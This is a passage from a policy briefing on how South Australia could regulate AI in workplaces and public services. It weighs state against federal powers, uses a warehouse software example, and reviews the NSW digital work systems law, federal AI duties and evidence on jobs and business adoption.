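| Surveillance of workers | State | Require notice or consent |
| Discrimination | Both | Make employers disclose and test software that ranks people |
| Crime | Mostly state | Ban harmful acts, such as making sexual deepfakes |
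| Planning | State | Control where data centres go (outside the Commission's terms) |
| Privacy | Federal for larger businesses, state for its own agencies | Tighten the rules for state agencies |
| Consumer protection | Both, through a shared national law | Seek other governments' agreement to changes |
| Pay, hours and dismissal in private firms | Federal | Ask for federal changes |
| Copyright and online safety | Federal | Ask for federal changes |

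Purchasing deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a contract can bind a company in San Francisco that a state Act could hardly reach. The company has to accept the terms if it wants the sale. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach by emailing a generic public inbox (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). A useful contract term would name an official whom the company must call within a day of an incident. However, South Australia has fewer than two million people, and a large supplier might refuse terms that it would accept from several states together.

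State and federal criminal laws can complement each other. A 2024 federal law, based on the federal power over communications, made it an offence to share a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent over the internet or by phone. It doesn't cover someone who makes such an image but never shares it. States can also ban making these images, and several, including South Australia, have moved to do so.

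States also help to decide who may practise law or medicine. Laina Chan, a barrister who founded the legal AI company MiAI Law, told Mitchell that people were already relying on general-purpose chatbots for legal and medical advice, and that "fluency should never be mistaken for expertise". She wanted a royal commission to work out where human judgement must remain central. A South Australian law stops an unqualified person from practising as a lawyer, but nobody wrote it with a chatbot in mind. (Chan sells a specialised alternative to those chatbots, though that doesn't make her wrong.)

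The state can do little about copyright except lobby. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that Albanese has continued to rule out a text and data mining exception, which would let companies train models on people's work without permission. But South Australia owns the copyright in much of its own material, such as curriculum documents, and can decide whether AI companies may train on it.

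### One Adelaide warehouse

Most workplaces fall under both state and federal law. Suppose a private company with 200 staff runs a warehouse in Adelaide. It buys software that ranks job applicants, sets the rosters, and tells each picker which item to fetch next and how many seconds to take.

**Ranking applicants.** If the software learned from records of the company's past hires, it might mark down anyone with a long gap in their work history. That would count against mothers more often than other applicants. South Australia's Equal Opportunity Act 1984 bans discrimination against job applicants on grounds such as sex, race, age and disability. It also covers requirements that look neutral but disadvantage one group without good reason. Federal discrimination laws and the federal Fair Work Act 2009 ban much of the same conduct.

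The law already prohibits biased ranking, but a rejected applicant would find it very hard to prove bias. She probably doesn't know that software ranked her, let alone why she came 140th. New federal privacy rules that start on 10 December 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*) will help a little. Businesses under the Privacy Act will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. The applicant would still get only a general notice on a website, not an explanation of her own result, and most businesses with turnover of $3 million or less are exempt from the Act.

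South Australia could fill this gap by requiring employers to tell applicants when software ranks them, test the rankings for unequal results, and keep the test results for the state's equal opportunity commissioner. The Fair Work Act expressly leaves the state's Equal Opportunity Act in force, so section 109 would probably not invalidate these requirements.

The state has much less room to regulate how employers set rosters. In 2006 the High Court let the federal parliament use its power over companies to regulate how they treat their staff. South Australia then gave the federal parliament power over employment in the rest of its private sector from 2010. The Fair Work Act now sets a standard full-time week of 38 hours plus reasonable extra hours, and an award (a binding set of minimum conditions for an industry) adds detail for warehouse workers.

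The award requires employers to consult staff about changes to their regular rosters. It also requires consultation about major new technology, but only after the employer has made a definite decision to introduce it. Workers might reasonably want a say earlier, but South Australia can't give them one by passing its own employment law, because the Fair Work Act excludes state laws whose main purpose is to regulate workplace relations. The commissioners could ask for a federal change, and Ross would know what to ask for from his tribunal experience.

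But the Fair Work Act leaves workplace safety to the states. If the software schedules a forklift driver to finish at midnight and start again at six, her tiredness is a safety risk, and the state can regulate that. A court would look at what the law did, so putting "safety" in the title wouldn't make a general law on rosters valid.

If the warehouse belonged to the state and stored supplies for public hospitals, South Australia could write rules for its rostering software directly, because the state kept the power to regulate the employment of its own public servants.

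South Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2012 applies to employers who use software to set the pace of work. It requires a business to protect its workers' health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable, and since December 2023 the state's regulations have also required employers to manage psychosocial risks, such as excessive demands. A picking rate that injures workers' backs or leaves them no time to go to the toilet is very likely a breach already. But the Act doesn't mention software, and anyone investigating an injury may find it hard to learn how the software set the rate.

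**Workplace surveillance.** The software has to record what each picker does to set a pace, and this monitoring is perhaps the clearest gap in state law. South Australia's Surveillance Devices Act 2016 restricts software that monitors a computer, but the required consent comes from the computer's owner or manager, which in a warehouse is the employer. This part of the Act therefore gives little protection to a picker whose handheld scanner logs every pause. New South Wales has a separate Workplace Surveillance Act 2005, which generally requires 14 days' notice before monitoring starts. The Fair Work Act leaves workplace surveillance to the states, so South Australia could pass a similar law.

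### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

The nearest state precedent for the pacing problem is a New South Wales Act that received assent on 18 February 2026. It made the state the first in Australia to specifically regulate workplace safety risks from AI, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The drafters removed "software" from an earlier draft of the definition because it might have covered email.

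Under the Act, a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that a digital work system doesn't endanger workers through the way it allocates work. The business has to consider whether the system creates any of these risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable measures of performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring
- unlawful discrimination.

That describes the Adelaide picker's complaints quite well. The duty probably wouldn't help the rejected applicant, because it concerns work given to existing workers.

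Mallesons reports that many commentators thought the new duty unnecessary because the general safety duty was already broad enough. The state's treasurer more or less agreed, saying the bill was meant to put the point "beyond doubt". An explicit duty still has some value, because an employer who buys rostering software may not otherwise think of it as a safety hazard the way she would a forklift.

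Employers objected far more strongly to the powers the Act gives unions. A union official with a safety entry permit will be able to require "reasonable assistance" to inspect a system connected with a suspected breach, provided she gives between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to $66,770. Business groups said unions might gain access to internal emails, payroll and personnel files. However, SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* points out that permit holders could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach. The Act adds the employer's duty to help, which matters because a permit holder can't learn much about a digital system by looking at a server, as she could by watching a conveyor belt.

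The fight over access also delayed the law. The lower house version of the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) called for guidelines on union access but did not require public consultation on them. Opposition parties won changes in the upper house, so SafeWork NSW must now consult the public before it issues the guidelines. The main duties can't start until at least a month after that. As of June 2026 they had not started, so nobody could yet say whether the law made warehouses safer.

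The New South Wales Liberal and National parties have promised to repeal it if they win government. New South Wales votes on 27 March 2027, three months before the Commission's deadline, so the commissioners should know before they finish whether their best precedent is likely to remain law.

They also have to consider whether one state should go ahead alone. South Australia's safety Act follows a model that most states share, which makes compliance simpler for a company with warehouses in both Sydney and Adelaide. The *Best Practice Review discussion paper* (2025), part of a review of that model, examined how the states' variations affect it. According to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), the finished review came out on 19 October 2026 and called for a national AI strategy covering surveillance, work allocation and work intensity.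 A strategy is not a law, but if the model law eventually covers digital work systems, New South Wales must review its own version.

South Australia has previously changed its safety Act without waiting for other jurisdictions. The South Australian Government's *Work Health and Safety (Review Recommendations) Amendment Bill 2024* (2024), a draft for public comment, proposed amendments following the state's own review. The commissioners could recommend the New South Wales duty now, since a careful employer would have to do little to comply, and postpone a recommendation on union access until there is some evidence of how it works.

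### Where federal AI law stands

Until 2026 the federal government relied mostly on voluntary documents and existing law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails for AI. It preferred laws that apply to any technology, to avoid discouraging innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The government dropped its plan for a dedicated AI Act the same year, as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported.

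Albanese changed course in a speech on 15 July 2026. He promised mandatory national standards and set up an Office of AI in his own department. This office is separate from South Australia's Office for AI. The government later named five priorities for AI safety. Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* lists them as a legal duty of care for AI companies, privacy, safety at work, consumer law and automated decisions. The work on workplace safety and automated decisions could affect the Adelaide warehouse, so the commissioners should ask the ministers responsible what they plan to do.

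By early October the government was consulting on the standards, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). When he proposed the AI safety regulator in November, Albanese also announced six duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. So reports that they would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
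- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
- let independent assessors examine their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- respond as standards and rules change.

None of these duties is in force. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) makes clear that the regulator that will enforce them depends on a future law, although So wrote that the government "has established" it and the headline on Mills's article describes Australia as legislating the duties. In November the government still had no date for introducing them, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

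The six duties would apply to companies such as OpenAI, but not to a small Sydney firm that sells rostering software or the warehouse that buys it. If the federal bill stays that narrow, the states will keep most of their current freedom to regulate how people use AI.

### Starting a national law from Adelaide

A state can also try to influence the laws it can't make. Griffith and Shueard (2026), in *South Australian Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence*, thought the Commission's advice might affect federal policy on privacy, workplace obligations and consumer protection. Wright and Guma (2026) expected it to become "a blueprint for national AI policy debate". All four are lawyers writing for business clients, so they have some reason to take a new inquiry seriously, but South Australia has influenced laws beyond its power before.

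In May 2024 Malinauskas asked Robert French, a former chief justice of the High Court, how the state could legally keep children off social media. The government released French's report on 8 September, with a bill he had drafted. The bill would have banned accounts for children under 14 and required a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. Social media companies, rather than children or parents, would have been responsible for applying these rules, and a state regulator would have enforced them.

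Two days later, Albanese promised a national law. The federal parliament passed one on 29 November 2024, 82 days after French's report came out, so South Australia never needed its own bill. The federal law kept French's central idea, that platforms must take reasonable steps to keep children off. But it raised the age to 16, allowed no exception for parental consent, and gave enforcement to the federal eSafety Commissioner, with penalties of up to $49.5 million. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025.

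The state deserves only part of the credit for the law. The federal government funded a trial of age checks in May 2024, before French had written anything, and in June the federal opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised an age limit of 16. Both major parties were already moving towards an age limit, but French's report probably brought the law forward and showed that it could be drafted.

AI is much harder to make rules for. French had one question to answer, which led to a simple rule against accounts below a certain age. The Commission has seven subjects, and no single rule would cover hospital diagnosis, essay marking and warehouse rosters. French also handed over a finished bill, which a prime minister can adopt in two days. The Commission may produce something much less specific, and a prime minister couldn't adopt a general account of a good society that quickly.

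The order of events also differs from 2024, when the state had a detailed plan before the federal government did. This time Albanese announced his standards nearly four weeks before Malinauskas announced the inquiry, and the federal law may pass before the Commission reports. Albanese already considers AI important. Matulionyte (2026) quotes him calling it "a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media".

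The social media ban for children also required little of employers, whereas a badly written AI rule might make an Adelaide factory less productive.

The Commission could still copy French's method on a smaller scale. If it wants staff to have a say before an employer buys rostering software, it could draft an amendment to the Fair Work Act and publish it with its report.

### How much should the state regulate?

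Toby Walsh expects the federal government will eventually have to take responsibility for regulating AI, because the companies and their products operate nationally and globally. But he told Syron that a South Australian inquiry could help "kick start" federal action, as the state had done with social media. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Ethical AI in South Australia* (2023) similarly argued to the 2023 state committee that AI could be ethical only if the states, territories and federal government worked "in unison".

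Walsh is right about the companies that build the models. But the federal government has now started, and the argument applies less well to the users of AI. No federal regulator is likely to check how an Adelaide hospital tests its diagnostic software, and the state could do so without national agreement. Waiting for all the governments to act together could be an excuse for leaving the surveillance law unchanged.

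Anton van den Hengel worries more about too much regulation. He agreed that the pace of change was concerning, but warned that heavy rules would make Australians "bystanders in the AI race". He said that the harder a country makes life for AI companies, the less control it has, because "you wind up just importing other people's AI". In November, Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, reportedly welcomed the federal standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for the most advanced models, which meant attracting the computing power to train them.

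Van den Hengel's argument has some merit. A government whose country hosts the computers has more leverage than a customer, because it can threaten to withdraw permission as well as stop buying. But his argument is mostly about rules for building AI, and South Australia would mainly be making rules for using it. A requirement to tell job applicants that software ranked them applies equally to a product from Adelaide and one from California, so it doesn't push anyone towards the imported one. Compliance does cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than it costs OpenAI, so the commissioners should keep the paperwork short.

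The warehouse example also gives some support to the Productivity Commission's preference for existing laws. The law already bans biased hiring and dangerous picking rates, and a new "AI Act" for South Australia would mostly repeat those bans. The useful changes are smaller ones that would let people find out what the software is doing to them, so that they can use the rights they have.

The evidence that local firms fear losing investment is thin. According to the summary of Mitchell's article, firms warn that overreach "may drive investment offshore", but no company says so in the article itself. The local executive Mitchell quotes, Tom Cawley of the mining technology company MaxMine, welcomed the inquiry "provided it strikes the right balance". He wanted the state to capture AI's advantages "rather than watching them accrue elsewhere". Mitchell also reports that many of the state's AI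 firms think clearer rules will influence where global businesses invest, which could equally be an argument for or against regulation.

Albanese has argued both that AI rules can attract investment and that they can deter it. In July he said that getting the standards right would "enhance our appeal to international investors" by bringing clarity and faster approvals, Computer Weekly reported. But he also said that trying to legislate for every risk could lead to Australia "missing out on investment altogether", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. These statements are compatible, since a company may welcome a clear rule but be put off by many vague ones. Neither statement includes figures, and the commissioners could ask firms which rule would make them leave.

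A state has more reason than a country to worry that companies will leave to avoid its rules. A start-up that dislikes South Australian law can move to Melbourne and keep its Australian customers, so strict rules that apply only to developers in Adelaide would drive out some companies and protect hardly anyone. Rules about AI in local workplaces are harder to escape, because a warehouse that serves Adelaide has to be near the city. Conditions on state purchases carry the least risk, since they apply to any company that wants to sell to the government, wherever it is based.

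## What is known about AI, jobs and growth in South Australia?

South Australia has little evidence of its own on how AI is affecting jobs. Surveys suggest local firms are adopting AI quickly and South Australians are warier of it than other Australians. But the state government does not appear to have published an estimate of how many jobs AI could affect, so the commissioners will have to start from national studies. These show no widespread layoffs up to early 2026. They also show slower growth in the occupations AI could most easily automate, though AI may not be the reason.

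### How researchers estimate exposure

Most Australian work on the subject builds on *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), a study by Jobs and Skills Australia, the federal agency that advises on workforce needs. It covers generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. The study divides each occupation into tasks and estimates whether generative AI could automate each task (do it in place of a person) or augment it (help a person do it). It then combines these estimates into a score for the occupation.

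A receptionist, for example, books appointments, types letters, answers calls and calms down angry visitors. AI could type the letters, make most of the bookings and help with the calls, but it would be little use with angry visitors. The job would get a high score for automation even though AI couldn't do all of it.

Scores for automation can run from 0 to 1. The actual ones run from 0.10 to 0.81, according to DEWR's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a July report by the federal employment department. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by their scores:

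| Exposure to automation | Some of the largest occupations |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | Aged and disabled carers, electricians, truck drivers |
| Second fifth | Kitchenhands, motor mechanics, police |
| Middle fifth | Registered nurses, school teachers, storepersons |
| Fourth fifth | Sales assistants, office managers, welfare support workers |
| Highest fifth | General clerks, programmers, accountants, receptionists |

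Jobs and Skills Australia estimated that generative AI could augment about 55 per cent of tasks across the workforce and automate 13 per cent. The Australian Government (2026) cited these figures in its response to a parliamentary inquiry into digital workplaces. Women hold about 56 per cent of the jobs in the most exposed fifth but only about 30 per cent in the least exposed fifth. A retraining scheme designed around factory closures could therefore easily miss the people who need it.

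The exposure scores describe what AI could do in 2025. Companies now also sell AI agents, and scores that assess each task separately may understate what agents can replace. The scores also don't measure algorithmic management. For example, truck drivers are in the least exposed fifth, but software may choose their routes and time their breaks.

Nobody seems to have published these scores for South Australia, but the commissioners could easily calculate them by matching the existing scores with census figures on occupations in the state. A town with many carers and tradespeople would score as less exposed than a suburb with many clerks and accountants.

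### Why exposure is not the same as job loss

An exposed job is safe while the employer doesn't use AI, and many employers don't yet. When they do, the number of jobs can rise or fall. Suppose ten accountants prepare 1,000 tax returns a year, and AI halves the time each return takes. The firm needs only five accountants if it still has 1,000 returns to prepare, but it needs all ten if it cuts its prices and attracts 2,000, and more than ten if it attracts more than that.

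DEWR calls the first result displacement and the second a productivity effect. It adds a third possibility, that new technology creates tasks nobody did before. Economists cannot tell from theory which will be strongest.

Exposure scores can be misleading. Programmers are in the most exposed fifth, but their employment in Australia grew by 25 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and February 2026. Some of that growth may have come from companies hiring people to build AI products.

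Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ widely. DEWR quotes the Nobel Prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu as expecting AI to heavily affect only 5 per cent of jobs over ten years. It also quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei knows more about what the next models will do, while Acemoglu has studied how earlier technologies changed work. The premier's warning of a rapid fall in demand for some jobs is closer to Amodei's view.

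SBS reported that economic modelling for the Jobs and Skills Australia study suggested unemployment might rise temporarily. The result depended heavily on how fast employers adopt AI, which is unknown, and the modelling assumed that governments would do little to manage the change. It is therefore a poor forecast for South Australia, where the government has just set up an inquiry for that purpose.

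### What has happened to jobs so far

DEWR found no sign of broad upheaval in the Australian labour market. Unemployment averaged 4.2 per cent in the three months to February 2026, lower than at any time in the decade before COVID. The mix of occupations was also changing no faster than usual. It should have changed faster if AI were eliminating some jobs and creating others.

Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by 5.6 per cent between November 2022 and February 2026, or about 1.7 per cent a year. Employment in the least exposed fifth grew by 9.5 per cent, or about 2.8 per cent a year.

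This comparison can't show that AI was responsible, because clerical work was shrinking long before ChatGPT. DEWR therefore built a statistical model covering 355 occupations from February 2015 to February 2026 to test whether employment in the more exposed occupations had fallen further below its earlier trend than employment in the others. It found a small effect. In an occupation with exposure one standard deviation above average (high, but not extreme), employment was about 2 per cent below its earlier trend. For an occupation with 10,000 workers, that would be about 200 jobs, most of them probably lost through slower hiring.

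The result held when DEWR allowed for how sensitive each occupation is to the business cycle. It was no longer statistically significant when the department used either of two other measures of exposure, or left the COVID period out of the earlier trend. The finding is weak because it depends on which exposure measure is used. But the effect was clearer in the most recent quarters, as it would be if employers needed time to work out how to use AI. The commissioners should treat it as an early warning that may turn out to be false.

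Amanda Rishworth, the federal employment minister, said in *Australia's labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI* that AI "is not causing broad disruption to Australia's labour market". This was a firmer claim than her department made, as it had written only that there was no evidence of such disruption to date.

Two other Australian studies from 2026, both cited by DEWR, were also fairly reassuring. Researchers at CSIRO found no negative effects on employment. In a working paper using linked government records, Gross found that earnings and hiring were no worse overall in the more exposed occupations, though there were some signs that employers were hiring fewer young people in them. The earnings result is useful because DEWR didn't study wages.

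### The first job

Young workers may feel the effects first because AI is better at book learning than at the practical knowledge people pick up over years in a job. An employer can also cut junior positions without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave.

DEWR's national figures don't show this happening on a large scale. Employment of people aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than employment of older people since ChatGPT appeared, and more young graduates are in jobs that need a degree. But hiring in general has slowed. The share of workers who had started with their employer in the previous three months was 4.2 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent in November 2022 and below the pre-COVID average of 5.1 per cent. DEWR thinks most of the fall came from fewer people moving between jobs, and rising interest rates are at least as good an explanation as AI.

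Jobs and Skills Australia expected entry-level roles to change more than disappear, with junior staff spending more of their time checking AI output. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) similarly found that advertisements for junior roles highly exposed to AI were seven times as likely to ask for traditionally senior skills, such as leadership, as those for the least exposed junior roles. PwC is a consultancy that sells advice on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for schools and universities, because graduates can't easily learn to supervise work they have never done.

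### What workers expect

The SA Unions (2026) statement welcoming the Commission cites an Ipsos poll in which 53 per cent of workers expected AI to make the job market worse within three to five years and 45 per cent thought AI was making them more replaceable. The statement describes the poll as "recent" but gives no date, sample size or exact questions, and does not specify whether any of the workers were South Australian. The commissioners should ask for the full results before quoting the poll.

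South Australians seem to be unusually sceptical about AI. In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan (2025) reported that 73 per cent of them thought AI created more problems than it solved, the highest share in any state, compared with 65 per cent nationally. State samples in national polls are often small, so South Australia may not be ahead of Tasmania, on 71 per cent, but its ten-point gap with New South Wales, on 63 per cent, is less likely to be due to chance.

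Australians are also anxious about work in general. In the Australian National University's ANUpoll of March 2026, employed people put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 26.8 per cent on average. That is about as high as during the COVID lockdowns, and far higher than you would expect with unemployment near 4 per cent.

These polls are poor evidence of how many jobs AI will eliminate, because worried workers can't predict this any better than confident ones. The polls still matter for policy, because people who expect to lose their jobs spend less and are unlikely to show an employer how software could do part of their work.

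### Complaints about algorithmic management

SA Unions says AI is already affecting how employers across the state monitor and assess workers. Its secretary, Dale Beasley, said software in some workplaces sets people's hours and pace and determines who gets promoted. The union body also complained of heavier workloads, unrealistic targets, intrusive surveillance and discrimination in hiring. It said big employers had used AI to cut jobs without consulting anyone.

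Its statement named no employer and gave no figures on how common these practices are. The national studies don't help, because DEWR left out surveillance and the intensity of work. The complaints may well be accurate, but nobody knows whether they apply to a few warehouses or a tenth of the state's workplaces. It would be cheap to survey South Australian workers on whether software sets their hours or pace, and the commissioners would probably learn more from that than from another poll about the future.

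The complaint about consultation is better supported. SBS reported that in July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank made 45 customer service staff redundant because of AI, then reversed the decision after the Finance Sector Union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission. (Ross had left the Fair Work Commission by then.) This is one case, and the bank is not South Australian, but it shows that a large employer can misjudge such a change.

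In a union survey published through Medianet, only 31 per cent of workers said they had some or a lot of influence over AI at work. Large majorities wanted tougher rules, including a duty to consult, limits on surveillance and more openness about how software makes decisions. A union survey is likely to find support for union positions, but Roy Morgan's figures suggest the demand for caution is real.

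Unions want a say before employers introduce AI. McNamara (2026), in *Worker union criticises 'uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric' AI rollout*, reported that the Australian Services Union told the federal committee the rollout of AI had been "uncoordinated" and centred on employers and developers. The union asked for a "worker-first approach" and more openness about planned changes. SA Unions wants training, safeguards against harm, and a share of the gains for workers. A share of the gains is the hardest of these to turn into a recommendation, because a state has almost no power over private-sector pay.

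Employers in South Australia do not appear to have answered these complaints directly. In New South Wales, business groups mainly opposed union officials' right to inspect software and objected less to the duty to keep it safe. The South Australian Business Chamber, the state's main employer group, has concentrated on helping members adopt AI. In *Bridging the AI gap*, its policy adviser Buttfield (2025) wrote that the chamber wants the state government to provide a free tool for businesses to test their digital skills. She also reported that only 16.7 per cent of the state's businesses had an internal AI policy. The rest will often not have decided what their rostering software may record about workers.

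The two sides may agree more on consultation than they appear to. The Australian Government cited OECD case studies in which employers often credited consultation for the success of an AI project. Companies that agree to be studied are probably better managed than most, so consultation may help less elsewhere. Still, an order picker knows which shelves take longer to reach, and software designed without her help will set the wrong pace.

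The federal government held an AI Employment and Workplaces Forum in April 2026. Seven months later, the federal committee was still asking the government to encourage earlier consultation.

### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from about one in eight to three in four. The highest comes from the chamber's survey in South Australia. Buttfield reported that 24.2 per cent of firms surveyed were not using AI at all in the September quarter of 2025, down from 41.9 per cent a year earlier. More than 70 per cent thought AI would be important to their future.

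The lowest figure comes from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, which surveyed nearly 7,000 businesses for *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*. The figures in between come from a tracking survey for the National AI Centre, a federal body that helps businesses adopt AI, and a survey by NAB, a large bank. Saadeldin (2026) describes the National AI Centre survey in *AI adoption insights*.

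| Survey | Businesses | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australian Business Chamber | South Australian firms | September quarter 2025 | About 76% |
| National AI Centre | Small and medium, national | December 2025 to February 2026 | 43% |
| NAB | Small and medium, national | First quarter 2026 | 40% |
| ABS | Employing businesses, national | 2024–25 financial year | 12% |

Timing explains part of the gap, because the ABS asked about a year that ended in June 2025, but the wording of the questions probably matters more. The National AI Centre counts limited, one-off use, so a plumber who once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement could count as an adopter. Owners may also not know that their staff use AI. Jobs and Skills Australia found a lot of "shadow use", in which employees use AI without their employer's oversight. Firm size doesn't explain the gap, since the ABS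 found that even among large businesses only 35 per cent used AI.

The chamber's 76 per cent almost certainly overstates adoption across the state, because firms that answer a business group's survey are unlikely to be typical. The change over a year is more believable, provided similar firms answered both times. It also fits the national rise from 1 per cent in 2022–23 to 12 per cent two years later, reported in the ABS's *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026).

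In Saadeldin's figures, about 65 per cent of firms that didn't use AI distrusted its decisions or wanted to keep people in control, 54 per cent said it wasn't relevant to their business, and 19 per cent didn't know how to use it. Fewer than 30 per cent of firms in construction and agriculture used AI. Saadeldin thinks businesses need to see examples from firms like their own. That may be right for some, but others, such as a fencing contractor, could be correct that AI isn't relevant to their work.

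The Productivity Commission has estimated that AI will raise productivity by at least 2.3 per cent over a decade, adding $116 billion to the national economy, though the Australian Government calls such estimates "highly uncertain". South Australia has about 7 per cent of the country's people, so it would receive roughly $8 billion if the gains were split evenly by population. They may not be, because the ABS found that AI use was highest in media and telecommunications, professional services and finance, and a state with less of that work would gain less.

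### Does South Australia have an advantage?

The claim that the state is ahead rests mainly on its research. Van den Hengel, who founded the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, told Syron that South Australia was well placed because it had strong research, experience turning it into products, and a "brilliant set of start-ups". The institute also gives local firms some direct help. In October 2025 it launched a free online tool that draws up an AI plan for a business.

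Adelaide University has plenty of expertise to offer the Commission. Its *Artificial Intelligence Experts* (2026) lists 33 academics who could discuss the inquiry with the media, in fields from medical imaging to creative writing. Work is the premier's main concern, but only one entry mentions AI's effect on a workforce, in health care. The Responsible AI Research Centre adds to the state's research effort, but it is too new to have much effect on local business.

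The commercial side of the claim is harder to check. Mitchell describes a growing cluster of AI firms linked to mining, defence and advanced manufacturing, and MaxMine, a local company, has built its own AI product. But neither Mitchell nor van den Hengel says how many such firms there are, how many people they employ or what they sell. Other cities have AI institutes and start-ups too, so the state would need that information to show that it is ahead of Melbourne or Sydney.

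Recent business conditions don't settle the question either. In November 2025 the chamber published a release titled *SA economy leads the way as business embraces AI*, with its state confidence index at 90.9, about ten points above the national one. By March 2026, according to Deloitte, the chamber's survey showed the second-lowest confidence since 2001 and the lowest profitability in 20 years. AI is unlikely to have caused either the optimism or the slump. But less profitable firms have less money to spend on software and training, however good the local research is.

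On this evidence, the state is strong in AI research, but its strength in AI business is unproven. A winery in the Barossa Valley can buy the same chatbot as one in Victoria, so it gains from being near the institute only if someone there helps it with a problem the chatbot can't solve.

### Evidence the Commission could still collect

Some of the missing figures may be easy to get. The ABS business survey includes data for each state, according to the ABS's *Characteristics of Australian Business methodology* (2026), so the commissioners could ask the bureau for a South Australian adoption rate to compare with the chamber's. DEWR plans to update its employment figures every quarter, but had to wait until late 2026 because the bureau was changing how it classifies occupations. New results could come out while the commissioners are working. If the exposed occupations have fallen further behind,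 and other exposure scores now produce the same result, the case that AI is reducing employment will be much stronger.

National surveys include too few young bookkeepers in Adelaide, for example, to show reliably what is happening to them. DEWR suggests using the payroll records that employers send to the tax office. Those could show whether local firms have stopped hiring juniors, but not why. The commissioners could ask a dozen large employers in private how many entry-level positions they have left unfilled since they brought in AI, and what the software now does instead.

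The commissioners can't know from data whether Acemoglu or Amodei is right about the next five years, but they could recommend help that depends on what happens. For example, the state could agree now to start free retraining if the number of clerical jobs falls by a set percentage within a year. This would cost almost nothing if Acemoglu is right, and if Amodei is right, receptionists who lose their jobs could retrain without waiting for another inquiry.

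## What is known about AI in the state's schools and public services?

South Australia uses AI in its public schools, hospitals and offices but has published few measurements of the results. Officials most often cite the time saved by an app that assesses students' English, but government documents give two different figures for it. The hospital trials are still running, and no published study appears to show whether the education department's chatbot, EdChat, helps students learn.

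### The minister and the trials

Chris Picton, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Economy, was previously health minister for four years. According to the South Australian Government, he is also responsible for state development, defence and space industries, and veterans.

Peter Meere runs the Office for AI, the small treasury unit that pays for trials in other agencies. He came from the education department, where he had led the policy response to AI, according to the South Australian Government's *Inaugural Director of the Office for AI*. Evans's *South Australian Treasurer Stephen Mullighan announces new $28m AI program* reported that the $28 million for the trials is spread over four years to 2028–29, starting with health care and policing.

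The Office for AI had approved nine trials by June 2026, according to *Key Takeaways* (Mina, 2026), a summary of a public sector conference by the company that organised it. The office's *Proof of Value program* page lists three of them, and Mina names three more.

| Trial | Agency | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|
| AU Scribe, which drafts clinical notes | Central Adelaide Local Health Network | March 2027 |
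| iScribe, a commercial product for the same job | Women's and Children's Health Network | April 2027 |
| Drafting of bushfire warnings | Country Fire Service | No date yet |
| Transcription for police | Not named | Not listed |
| Chatbot on property regulations | Housing department | Not listed |
| Traffic safety | Transport department | Not listed |

The office's page describes what each trial should achieve, such as less paperwork for doctors, but not how anyone will measure it. The office does not appear to have published results or a budget for any of the nine trials.

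Agencies also use AI outside this program. SA Water has one tool that reads documents and emails and another that answers staff questions about the utility's data. At the conference, transport officials said there had been no collisions at an expressway off-ramp since they began a trial of AI cameras there, and that they were extending the trial to two more interchanges. Mina's summary doesn't give the length of the trial or the number of crashes before it, so the lack of collisions may not mean the cameras helped.

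### The strategy that has not appeared

In January 2026 the Office for AI published a discussion paper on how the state government should use AI in its own work (South Australian Government, 2026). The paper proposed focusing on better services, efficiency, decisions and community engagement. It left out local councils, AI investment, sustainability and the future of work outside the public sector.

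The public had about three weeks to comment, until 20 February. In *A collaborative approach to developing a strategy for public service AI futures* (2026), the Office for AI promised a summary of the responses and a final strategy "later this year". At the end of October, the office's home page had a notice about the Commission but no finished strategy, and the government does not appear to have released one since. The office is also working on a second strategy, about AI in the wider economy.

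The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, sent the government 13 recommendations. Its paper, *An Artificial Intelligence (AI) strategy for the South Australian government*, recommends reviewing the strategy at least once a year, building a computing platform for all agencies to share, and making purchasing faster. The association's members would sell the government much of this, but the yearly review is sensible regardless. The discussion paper describes chatbots but not AI agents, which the association expects public servants to supervise as part of their ordinary work.

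Public servants at the June conference asked for approved tools, training and a standard way to check that a system was safe, and they ranked all of these above more strategy documents.

### How EdChat works

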